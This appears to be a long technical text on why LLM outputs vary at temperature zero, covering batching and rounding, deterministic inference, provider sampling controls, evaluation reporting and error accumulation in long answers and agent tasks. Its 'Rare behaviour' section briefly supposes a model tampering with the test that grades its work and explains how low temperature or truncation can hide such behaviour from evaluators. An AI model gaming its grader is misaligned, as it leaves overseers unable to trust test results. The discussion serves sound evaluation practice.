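Servers also vary how they process a single request. *Vosti* (2026), a study of deterministic inference, notes that a server may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens would process 128 tokens as four blocks. If the server had stored results for 80 of those tokens and the kernel handled the other 48 separately, it would need five blocks, three for the 80 and two for the 48, which would change the order of additions.

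### From a rounding difference to a different text

Most rounding differences have no effect on greedy decoding, which depends only on which logit is highest. A change of 0.01 doesn't matter if the top logit leads by 5, but it can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

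In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how close these ties are. They ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more digits of precision. The outputs differed on 59 problems. At the token where they first differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two logits were exactly equal in BF16. At comparable steps in the matching outputs, the median gap was about 5.9.

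Near-ties are more likely to occur in long answers. If one token in 10,000 flips, a 100-token answer changes about 1% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 63% of the time. After the first flip, the model continues from a different context, just as it would after a different random draw.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 completions and "New York City" in the other eight. The remaining variation came from later divergences.

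### How much the scores change

A different text often leads to the same final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K at temperature zero while changing only how many problems the server handled at once:

| Result | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
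| Accuracy with 8 problems at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Accuracy with 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Accuracy with all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |

Server load changed the wording of 60% of Qwen's answers but changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Both models solve most GSM8K problems easily, so few final answers depend on a near-tie between tokens.

Reasoning models on harder problems are much less stable. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score across the twelve setups, in percentage points:

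| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

An estimate from twelve scores is imprecise, but a standard deviation of 9.2 points is about the most that independent sampling could produce on 30 questions. For that model, greedy decoding in BF16 gave no more consistent scores across machines than sampling would have. The experiment also changed the hardware, so reruns on one machine would probably vary less. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.0 point, even though over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

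### Why a fixed seed doesn't help

A seed is the starting value for a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. Greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so a seed can't affect it.

At higher temperatures, a seed fixes the random numbers but not the token probabilities. Suppose the software picks the first token if the random number is below that token's probability, and another token otherwise. If the random number is 0.60003 and the probability is 0.6000, it picks another token. If a different order of additions raises the probability to 0.6001, it picks the first one. The contexts then differ, so the same random numbers can select different tokens from that point on. Other requests can also affect the random draws themselves. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which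 another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

Yuan and colleagues' AIME results give little support for their claim that evaluators who sample in BF16 may need more runs than those who use higher precision. They averaged 64 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of six setups at T = 0.7, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.6. Rounding differences probably just replace one set of random draws with another, and averaging over runs reduces the resulting variation as it does other sampling variation.

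### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and this can change the logits much more than the rounding alone would.

Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. If other users' tokens fill an expert, the software has to drop or redirect any further tokens. A request's answer would then depend on the other requests even if the arithmetic were exact. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs varied at temperature zero and listed expert routing as one of several disputed explanations.

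Later experiments show that this variation can occur without routing. Llama-3.1-70B has no experts, yet its text changed on 484 GSM8K problems when the server's load changed. The model in the Feynman experiment uses experts, but its 1,000 texts became identical once Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, so routing added no randomness of its own there, though it can amplify a rounding difference. These results don't rule out a larger role for routing in commercial models whose designs are secret.

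### Deterministic inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab made the texts identical with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, when such a kernel has to split a sum of 1,000 terms, it always uses pieces of 256 terms and a shorter last piece, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the available cores.

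Deterministic generation takes longer because the fastest way to compute a sum depends on the batch. In a test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, vLLM's default settings took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42.

SGLang and vLLM now have deterministic modes that evaluators can use with open models. SGLang's mode builds on these kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The modes can slow a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in it had to use the slower kernels.

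Xin and colleagues have greatly reduced this slowdown. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the server switches between them as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that determine which kernel runs and tunes them in advance for the expected workload. On GSM8K with 8 or 64 problems at a time, Detent took at most 6% longer per token than SGLang's standard settings, while SGLang's own deterministic mode took 38–76% longer than Detent.

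These methods guarantee identical answers only on the same setup. Du and colleagues could repeat their runs exactly within BF16 or within FP16, but 49–100% of outputs differed between the two formats, depending on the model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format switched 19% of GSM8K answers between right and wrong. Running everything in FP32 makes results much more consistent across machines, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

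A repeatable score is not necessarily more accurate. When an answer depends on a near-tie between tokens, a deterministic server always returns the result of one arbitrary order of additions. If that result is wrong, every rerun will be wrong, and the evaluator won't learn that a different order could just as easily have produced the right answer.

### What hosted services promise

Most major providers don't guarantee deterministic output. Anthropic warns in its API reference that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort. OpenAI also returns a "fingerprint" that changes when it updates its servers, but there is a small chance that answers will differ even when the seed and fingerprint both match. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated the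 seed setting in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its Azure service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even with matching seeds and fingerprints.

Cohere is an exception because it promises that the same seed will produce the same tokens unless Cohere updates the model. An evaluator can test such a promise by sending the same long request at busy and quiet times.

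Some reasoning models ignore the temperature setting, so *Wrong and More Confident* attributes their inconsistent answers to ordinary sampling, even in runs labelled "temperature zero".

### Early measurements on hosted models

The first broad measurements came before most of this explanation. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. The best and worst runs differed by up to 15 points. Ten runs with ordinary sampling would typically span about the same range if a model had a success probability q of 0.5 on each of 100 questions.

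Answers to individual questions varied even more. On college mathematics with example questions in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half the questions, and its full text was not identical across all ten runs for any question. Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of those questions correctly in at least one run, but only 3% in every run. This 72-point gap compares the best and worst results for each question, so it is much wider than the gap between any two actual runs.

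Longer outputs were less consistent, as the near-tie explanation predicts. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about what happened inside the hosted services. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without batching or other speed optimisations, its results were deterministic.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked how many repeats an evaluator needs. They gave six models questions about compass directions, using one set of 100 and another of 5,760, and repeated most tests up to 30 times. They described the uncertainty with a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the average score if someone repeats the experiment:

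average score ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here s is the standard deviation of the run scores, n is the number of runs, n′ is the number of runs in the future experiment, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is larger when n is small. Suppose three runs score 60%, 61% and 62%, so s is 1 point. The 95% prediction interval for the mean of another three runs is 61% ± 3.5 points. If both experiments had ten runs and s were the same, the interval would narrow to ± 1.0 points.

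Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed reduced the variation for most models but rarely removed it. Blackwell and colleagues concluded that three repeats at these settings are usually enough for a prediction interval no more than one point wide. Three repeats may not be enough for reasoning models, which generate longer outputs. The study's prompts asked for only the direction, so each answer had few tokens that could change between runs.

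Researchers who ran a small Llama 3 model on a laptop got identical results whenever they fixed the seed. They attributed this to the lack of distributed computing, but batching is a simpler explanation, since a laptop that handles one request at a time always has a batch size of one. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times each through Microsoft's and OpenAI's services. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0% respectively, a small but statistically significant difference.

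### ReasonBENCH and the role of token sampling

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured the variation in more complex systems. They ran ten reasoning strategies with GPT-4.1 Nano, and twelve models with direct prompts, 30 times on each of six tasks. A reasoning strategy is a procedure that may call a model many times, for example to explore several solutions and evaluate each one.

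The best strategy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the two averages is about as large as the standard deviation of a single run, and averaging ten runs of each strategy would raise the win rate to about 99%. This comparison used a temperature of 0.7, so it isn't evidence about temperature zero.

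Potatmitis and colleagues then tested three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The middle half of the scores covered a similar range at 0 and at 0.7, and in several cases a wider range at 0. They write in their introduction that this rules out token sampling as the dominant explanation for the variation, but later claim only that sampling is not a sufficient explanation.

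The results support only the weaker claim. Potatmitis and colleagues used a hosted model without a fixed seed, so its logits could change between runs even at temperature zero. They mention batching and expert routing as possible causes but leave them for future work.

When a strategy makes many calls, one flipped token can lead to a very different run, because later calls build on earlier results. If each call independently has a 10% chance of producing a different text at temperature zero, a strategy with 20 calls would take a different path 88% of the time. Long conversations can amplify a flip in the same way. Some strategies also make random choices of their own, such as which partial solution to pursue, and lowering the temperature doesn't affect those.

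The spread could therefore be the same at both temperatures even if sampling caused most of it at 0.7. Once nearly every run takes a different path, one source of randomness can produce almost as much spread as two. To separate the causes, a researcher could run the strategies on an open model with batch-invariant kernels and fix the strategies' random choices. The spread at temperature zero should then disappear, and raising the temperature to 0.7 would show how much variation sampling alone causes.

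## Which settings evaluators fix and report, and why

Evaluators generally use greedy decoding, the model developer's recommended settings, or a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The same model can score differently under each. Since 2025, developers have removed control over decoding settings from many of their newest models, so evaluators often can't choose them.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is simple and takes little compute, because an evaluator can ask each question once, with no random draws to average out. It is also unambiguous, since it means taking the most probable token in any software. With sampling, two evaluators who both report a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 may be using different distributions, because their software applies the two settings in a different order.

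The drawback of greedy decoding is that it tests only one of the many answers a model might give. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and two models give the correct one with probabilities of 51% and 49% at T = 1. The models are almost equally good, but with greedy decoding the first always gets the question right and the second always gets it wrong. Such differences tend to cancel out over a large benchmark, but may not over 30 questions.

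Greedy decoding can make reasoning models repeat themselves in loops, and it doesn't guarantee identical answers because of rounding differences. Miller warns that it can also turn sampling variance into variance that repeated runs can't reduce.

### The developer's recommended settings

A developer has usually tried its model at many settings and can warn against those that cause failures. An evaluator who follows this advice tests the model as the developer intends people to use it. For example, Google AI Studio, a website for trying Google's models, advises users to keep Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0 because lower values may harm its reasoning. One user quotes this advice in the forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip* and disagrees, complaining that the model makes unrequested changes to code at 1.0, but this is one person's experience.

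Recommendations can depend on the task. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives these values for its API, the interface through which other software uses its models:

| Use | Recommended temperature |
|---|---|
| Coding and mathematics | 0.0 |
| Data cleaning and analysis | 1.0 |
| General conversation and translation | 1.3 |
| Creative writing and poetry | 1.5 |

DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.0 for mathematics and 0.6 for its R1-Distill reasoning models, and its API defaults to 1.0. An evaluator running a mathematics benchmark could therefore use any of the three and describe it as DeepSeek's own setting, so "recommended settings" is not an adequate description without the numbers.

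Defaults can also change. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p in its API from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. An evaluator who left top-p blank in both April and June would have used two different settings. The default may also depend on which company serves the model, since AWS's *Request and Response* documentation for Claude models lists it as 0.999.

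Comparisons are harder to interpret when each model has its own decoding settings, because part of any difference in scores may come from the settings. A developer may also have chosen its recommended settings by trying many on public benchmarks. This would give its model a small advantage on those benchmarks, just as picking the highest-scoring of several equally good temperatures overstates a score.

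### Temperature 1 with no truncation

Sampling from the model's own distribution makes results easy to interpret, because how often an answer appears depends only on the model. At other settings, it also depends on the decoding rule.

These settings also match the way many developers sample during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes many answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The aim is to increase

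expected reward = sum over all answers of P(answer) × reward(answer)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The average reward of a set of sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of this sum if the software draws them at T = 1 with no truncation. At other settings, the developer would be estimating the reward of a different distribution, unless they corrected for the change. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on a question is simply the success probability q at T = 1. An evaluation at T = 1 therefore measures the same quantity that training tried to raise. This argument fails for a model whose developer trained it at another temperature, and outsiders often don't know which one a developer used.

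A temperature of 1 also affects all models equally, because it leaves every model's probabilities unchanged. The effect of a lower temperature depends on how uneven the probabilities already are. If there are two possible tokens, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of the more likely one from 99% to 99.95% in a confident model, and from 70% to about 80% in a less confident one. The same setting therefore changes the second model's behaviour much more.

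The main objection to evaluating at T = 1 without truncation is that many applications use a lower temperature or a truncation rule, so users may get different results. llama-server uses both by default. Some models also do noticeably worse at T = 1, as La Rosa found with Llama-3.1-8B. T = 1 without truncation is still the better standard for comparing models in general, and an evaluator who also cares about a particular product can report a second score at that product's settings.

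### How developers have removed the controls

With Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, Anthropic stopped accepting requests that set both temperature and top-p, and it applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could still get the baseline by setting top-p to 1 and leaving temperature at its default of 1.

From Claude Opus 4.7 on, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The guide recommends using the prompt to guide the model instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs".

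This policy also applies to newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that these settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three for the current Claude Fable 5.2. The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since the release notes explain how non-default values affect the hidden watermark in its text.

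Similarly, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values of temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Google Cloud's page on the model. The software developer Schmalbach reports that Google plans to return an error for these settings in future model generations.

OpenAI's rules on sampling settings depend on reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model writes before it answers. According to a table a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its effort is "none". GPT-5.4 appears to follow the same rule, which would explain why Shefa and colleagues chose it for its support of temperature changes while other researchers report that its temperature can't be set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from "low" to "max", with no "none",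 so under that rule the model would never accept a custom temperature.

| Model | Effect of a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | Works, but not together with top-p |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Returns an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | None |
| GPT-5.2 | Works only at reasoning effort "none" |

If a service ignores a setting instead of returning an error, the evaluator may not notice the problem, and the record can be misleading. OpenRouter drops the three settings without warning when a request goes to Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Sonnet 5. An evaluator could send T = 0 to ten models, get an answer from each, and report ten greedy results, although some of the models had used their default temperature.

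### Comparisons without a common temperature

An evaluator who requires greedy decoding for every model now has to leave out many of the strongest ones, because their settings are fixed. Running the open models greedily and the others at their defaults includes every model, but the scores then reflect two decoding rules. Song and colleagues found that weak models scored many points lower on programming tasks with sampling than with greedy decoding. Current models would probably lose much less, but an evaluator can't check this on a model with fixed settings.

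A temperature of 1 is the closest to a common setting. It is the default in DeepSeek's and Anthropic's APIs, and OpenRouter uses it when a request doesn't specify a temperature, according to its *Parameters* page. Truncation may still differ. If Anthropic's default top-p is still 0.99, nobody outside the company can sample from the full distribution of its newest models. An evaluator could match this by setting top-p to 0.99 on open models, as long as Anthropic doesn't change its default again.

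Reasoning effort is now the main control on many models, and it complicates comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so an evaluator who leaves the setting blank allows Fable more reasoning. Setting both to "high" removes the obvious mismatch, but the levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and other developers define their levels independently. Reporting the average number of tokens per answer makes the comparison clearer.

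A higher effort setting doesn't always give a better score. Anthropic warns that the "max" level can lead Opus 5 to overthink simple tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first said that Fable did best at "max" on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high". Without the effort level, another tester could not have known which result to reproduce.

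### A clinical benchmark with mixed settings

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, uses these conventions together. It tested 24 models on questions about patients' discharge summaries, which hospitals write at the end of a stay. Each of its 967 conversations covers one patient with up to five summaries. The benchmark has 8,036 questions about clinical content, each followed by a question about where the evidence appears in the summaries. The model chooses from five options each time, and its earlier answers stay in the context, but the reasoning behind them does not.

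Kim and colleagues used three kinds of settings:

| Models | Setting | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 17 models, including Gemini 3 Flash | Greedy decoding | 1 |
| 5 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | T = 0.6, as DeepSeek recommends | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | API default, because the temperature can't be set | 1 |

Kim and colleagues made understandable choices and reported them clearly, but they applied developers' recommendations inconsistently. They followed DeepSeek's but ran Gemini 3 Flash at T = 0, although Google advises keeping Gemini 3 at 1.0. Gemini still had the highest score of any model on the evidence questions, at 93.2%, so the low temperature can't have hurt it much there.

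The checklist attached to the paper states that greedy decoding is deterministic and that "error bars do not apply" to it. It adds that the benchmark is large enough for a single run to give stable results. The first claim leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since even a model that always gave the same answers would score differently on another 967 patients. It also doesn't apply to the seven models that didn't use greedy decoding.

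A single run is enough to calculate an error bar of this kind. Gemini 3 Flash answered every question in a conversation correctly, including those about evidence, in 52.1% of the 967 conversations. The standard error is

√(0.521 × 0.479 / 967) = 1.6 percentage points

which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%. GPT-5.4 got 38.5% of conversations entirely right, with an interval of similar width, so Gemini's lead on this measure is secure. On the content questions alone, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 87.5% to 84.9%. If the two scores were unrelated, the difference of 2.6 points would have a margin of error of about 3.1, so it could be chance. A paired analysis of the same conversations might settle the matter.

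This calculation uses conversations instead of questions because answers within a conversation are related, so treating all 8,036 questions as independent would make the error bars too narrow. Averaged over the 24 models, accuracy on a content question was 83.3% after a correct answer to the previous one and 74.9% after a wrong one. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the answer options and encouraged it to make some wrong options follow from earlier errors. This may explain some of the gap, but some patients' records are probably also harder throughout.

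A second run at another temperature could help explain an odd result. On an older set of 962 single questions about discharge summaries, Ministral-3-14B scored only 64.0%, far below a smaller model from the same family. It returned an empty response to 310 of the questions and got about 94% of the others right. Greedy decoding may have made this failure more common. If the token that ends the text has a 51% probability at the start of an answer, greedy decoding picks it every time, whereas sampling at T = 1 would pick it about half the time. If the probability is close to 100%, the temperature makes little difference.

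### Rare behaviour

Decoding settings matter most when an evaluator is looking for something a model seldom does, such as giving dangerous instructions or tampering with the test that grades its work. If a behaviour occurs in a share r of samples, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of samples, an evaluator who draws 100 samples has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. An evaluator needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the behaviour's rate, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 samples requires about 30,000. An evaluator who sees nothing in 100 samples can only conclude that the rate is probably below about 3%. At a rate of 1%, a model that receives a million similar requests would show the behaviour about 10,000 times.

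Lowering the temperature makes such behaviour harder to find. Suppose that it depends on a single choice between two tokens, and that the token leading to it has a probability of 1% at T = 1:

| Temperature | Chance per sample | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 87% | about 2,130 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99% | about 29,400 |
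| 0 | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

Truncation can also hide the behaviour. If the unlikely token's probability were slightly below 1%, a top-p of 0.99 would remove it, while a top-p of 0.999 would keep it. Anthropic's 2025 change to its default top-p could therefore make such a behaviour disappear from a test. It would also disappear for users who keep the default, but not for those who set top-p themselves.

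Real behaviours often depend on many tokens, so the effect of temperature is less predictable than in the table. Greedy decoding can exaggerate a behaviour. If the most probable token at each step leads to the behaviour, it will appear in every greedy run, however rare it is at T = 1.

The best settings for detecting a rare behaviour also depend on whether it occurs occasionally on every prompt or only on a few prompts. If one prompt in 100 always triggers it, an evaluator using greedy decoding on 100 randomly chosen prompts will find it 63% of the time, while one who repeats a single prompt 100 times will almost always miss it. If every prompt triggers it in 1% of samples, greedy decoding may never produce it. An evaluator who doesn't know which is the case should sample many different prompts several times each at T = 1.

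### A model reporting entry

Readers need the exact settings to repeat a test or judge whether two scores are comparable. The values below are invented examples of what an evaluator could publish for an open model run on their own server and for a hosted model with fixed sampling settings.

| Item | Open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Full name and release of the weights | Exact model ID, provider and test dates |
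| Temperature | 1.0 | Provider's default; not adjustable |
| Top-p | 1.0 | Provider's default; not adjustable |
| Top-k and other filters | Off | Provider's default; not adjustable |
| Token limit | 32,768, including reasoning; 2% of answers reached it | 64,000, including reasoning; 1% of answers reached it |
| Reasoning effort | No such setting; average of 9,400 tokens per answer | High, set explicitly; average of 12,100 tokens per answer |
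| Attempts | 8 on each of 500 questions | 8 on each of 500 questions |
| Software | Server name and version, number format, GPU type, grader version | API version, any intermediary service, grader version |
| Score and 95% error bar | 71.4% ± 0.7 on these questions; ± 3.5 on similar new ones | 74.0% ± 0.6 on these questions; ± 3.5 on similar new ones |

The same token limit can allow different amounts of text because models divide text into tokens differently. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models can use up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text. A limit of 32,768 tokens might then hold only as much text as about 24,300 tokens did before, so more answers could be cut short. Anthropic also warns that models that reason before they answer can reach a low limit before any of the answer appears. Evaluators can report the share of answers that reached the limit to show whether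 it affected the score.

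## How errors accumulate over the steps of one answer

A long answer gives a model many chances to go wrong. In the simplest description, every step succeeds with the same probability a, the step accuracy, whatever happened before it, and the model never repairs a mistake. Two steps then both succeed with probability a × a, and t steps with probability

P(all t steps correct) = aᵗ

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set aᵗ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(a) = ln(0.5), so

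t = ln(0.5) / ln(a)

If each step is correct with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that every step is correct falls to one half after 69 steps at a = 0.99 and after 693 steps at a = 0.999. When a is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69/(1 − a), so halving the error rate per step doubles the length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, extend the formula to any target success rate by replacing 0.5 with that rate. They use it to argue that raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change scores on a benchmark of short questions but would let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

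The argument is better known in a pessimistic form, which Sinha and colleagues trace to slides that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented in March 2023. One slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time.) LeCun set out the reasoning again a year later in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

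If the formula is applied to single tokens, with an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about 0.005% of the time. Yet reasoning models often solve hard mathematics problems in answers of that length. By the same formula, a model would need an error rate of about one in 95,000 tokens to succeed 90% of the time.

If a model can recover from a bad token, that token hasn't taken the answer outside the set of correct ones. Under this definition of an error, e includes only fatal errors, which the model can't recover from. The formula then holds whenever e is constant, but it doesn't show that fatal errors are common.

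### Repairing mistakes

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning, notice the problem and correct it, so the probability of being wrong can fall as well as rise.

A small change to the model allows for this. Suppose that a correct state becomes wrong with probability e at each step, and that the model repairs a wrong state with probability r at each later step. In the long run, errors and repairs balance:

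(share correct) × e = (share wrong) × r

so the share of steps in a correct state is r/(r + e). With a 1% error rate and a 20% chance of repair, this is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The table shows the chance of being in a correct state after a given number of steps, with the error rate fixed at 1%:

| Chance of repair at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
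| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Even a weak ability to repair mistakes stops accuracy from falling further as answers get longer. If a mistake has a 20% chance of being repaired at each step, it lasts five steps on average, so most wrong final answers come from mistakes near the end. About 63% of 100-step answers still contain at least one mistake, so a grader that required every step to be right would pass only 37% of them, while one that checked only the final answer would pass 95%.

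A model can fix only the mistakes it can detect and undo. In algebra, it can substitute its solution back into the original equation, which is still in the context. In programming, it can run tests if it has the tools. A misread question is much harder to catch, because every later check may rest on the same misreading. A wrong digit in the running total of a long sum is also hard to catch, because it looks as plausible as the right one.

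Agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser) often get useful feedback, but they can't reverse every action. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-support agent that can look up accounts, issue credits and refer a case to a person. Such an agent can search again if it looks up the wrong account, but another search won't recover a refund paid to the wrong customer.

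There is some evidence that agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts from a GPT-4-based agent and a later agent. The later agent adapted to mistakes much more often instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

### The half-life of an agent

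The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant. Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR provided data for testing this on realistic work. They gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured each task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. If it hasn't failed yet, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of that horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two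 lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit also suggested that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of those.

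Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp[−(t/λ)^κ]

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. During the task, the hazard rate stays constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, ranging from about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and was 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this evidence in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

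The choice of curve matters most for work that must be highly reliable. METR's logistic curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is only a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

However, a curve of this kind can fall even if failure doesn't become less likely as an agent works. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 99% chance of success in each ten-minute block, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Average success is 74.5% on ten-minute tasks, 61.5% on twenty-minute tasks and 54.8% on thirty-minute tasks. The apparent failure rate per block falls from 25.5% to 17.4% to 11.0%, although the rate is constant within every task, because hard tasks tend to fail early and the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

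Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the success curve declines gradually enough, a constant, falling or rising hazard rate within tasks could have produced it, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which. Repeated runs of each task can help, because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Using repeated runs on METR's data, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard rate for five leading models in the older release, and less consistent evidence for models in the newer one. This conclusion assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length, which was false when Zhao tested it on a simpler task.

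### Error rates that rise with length

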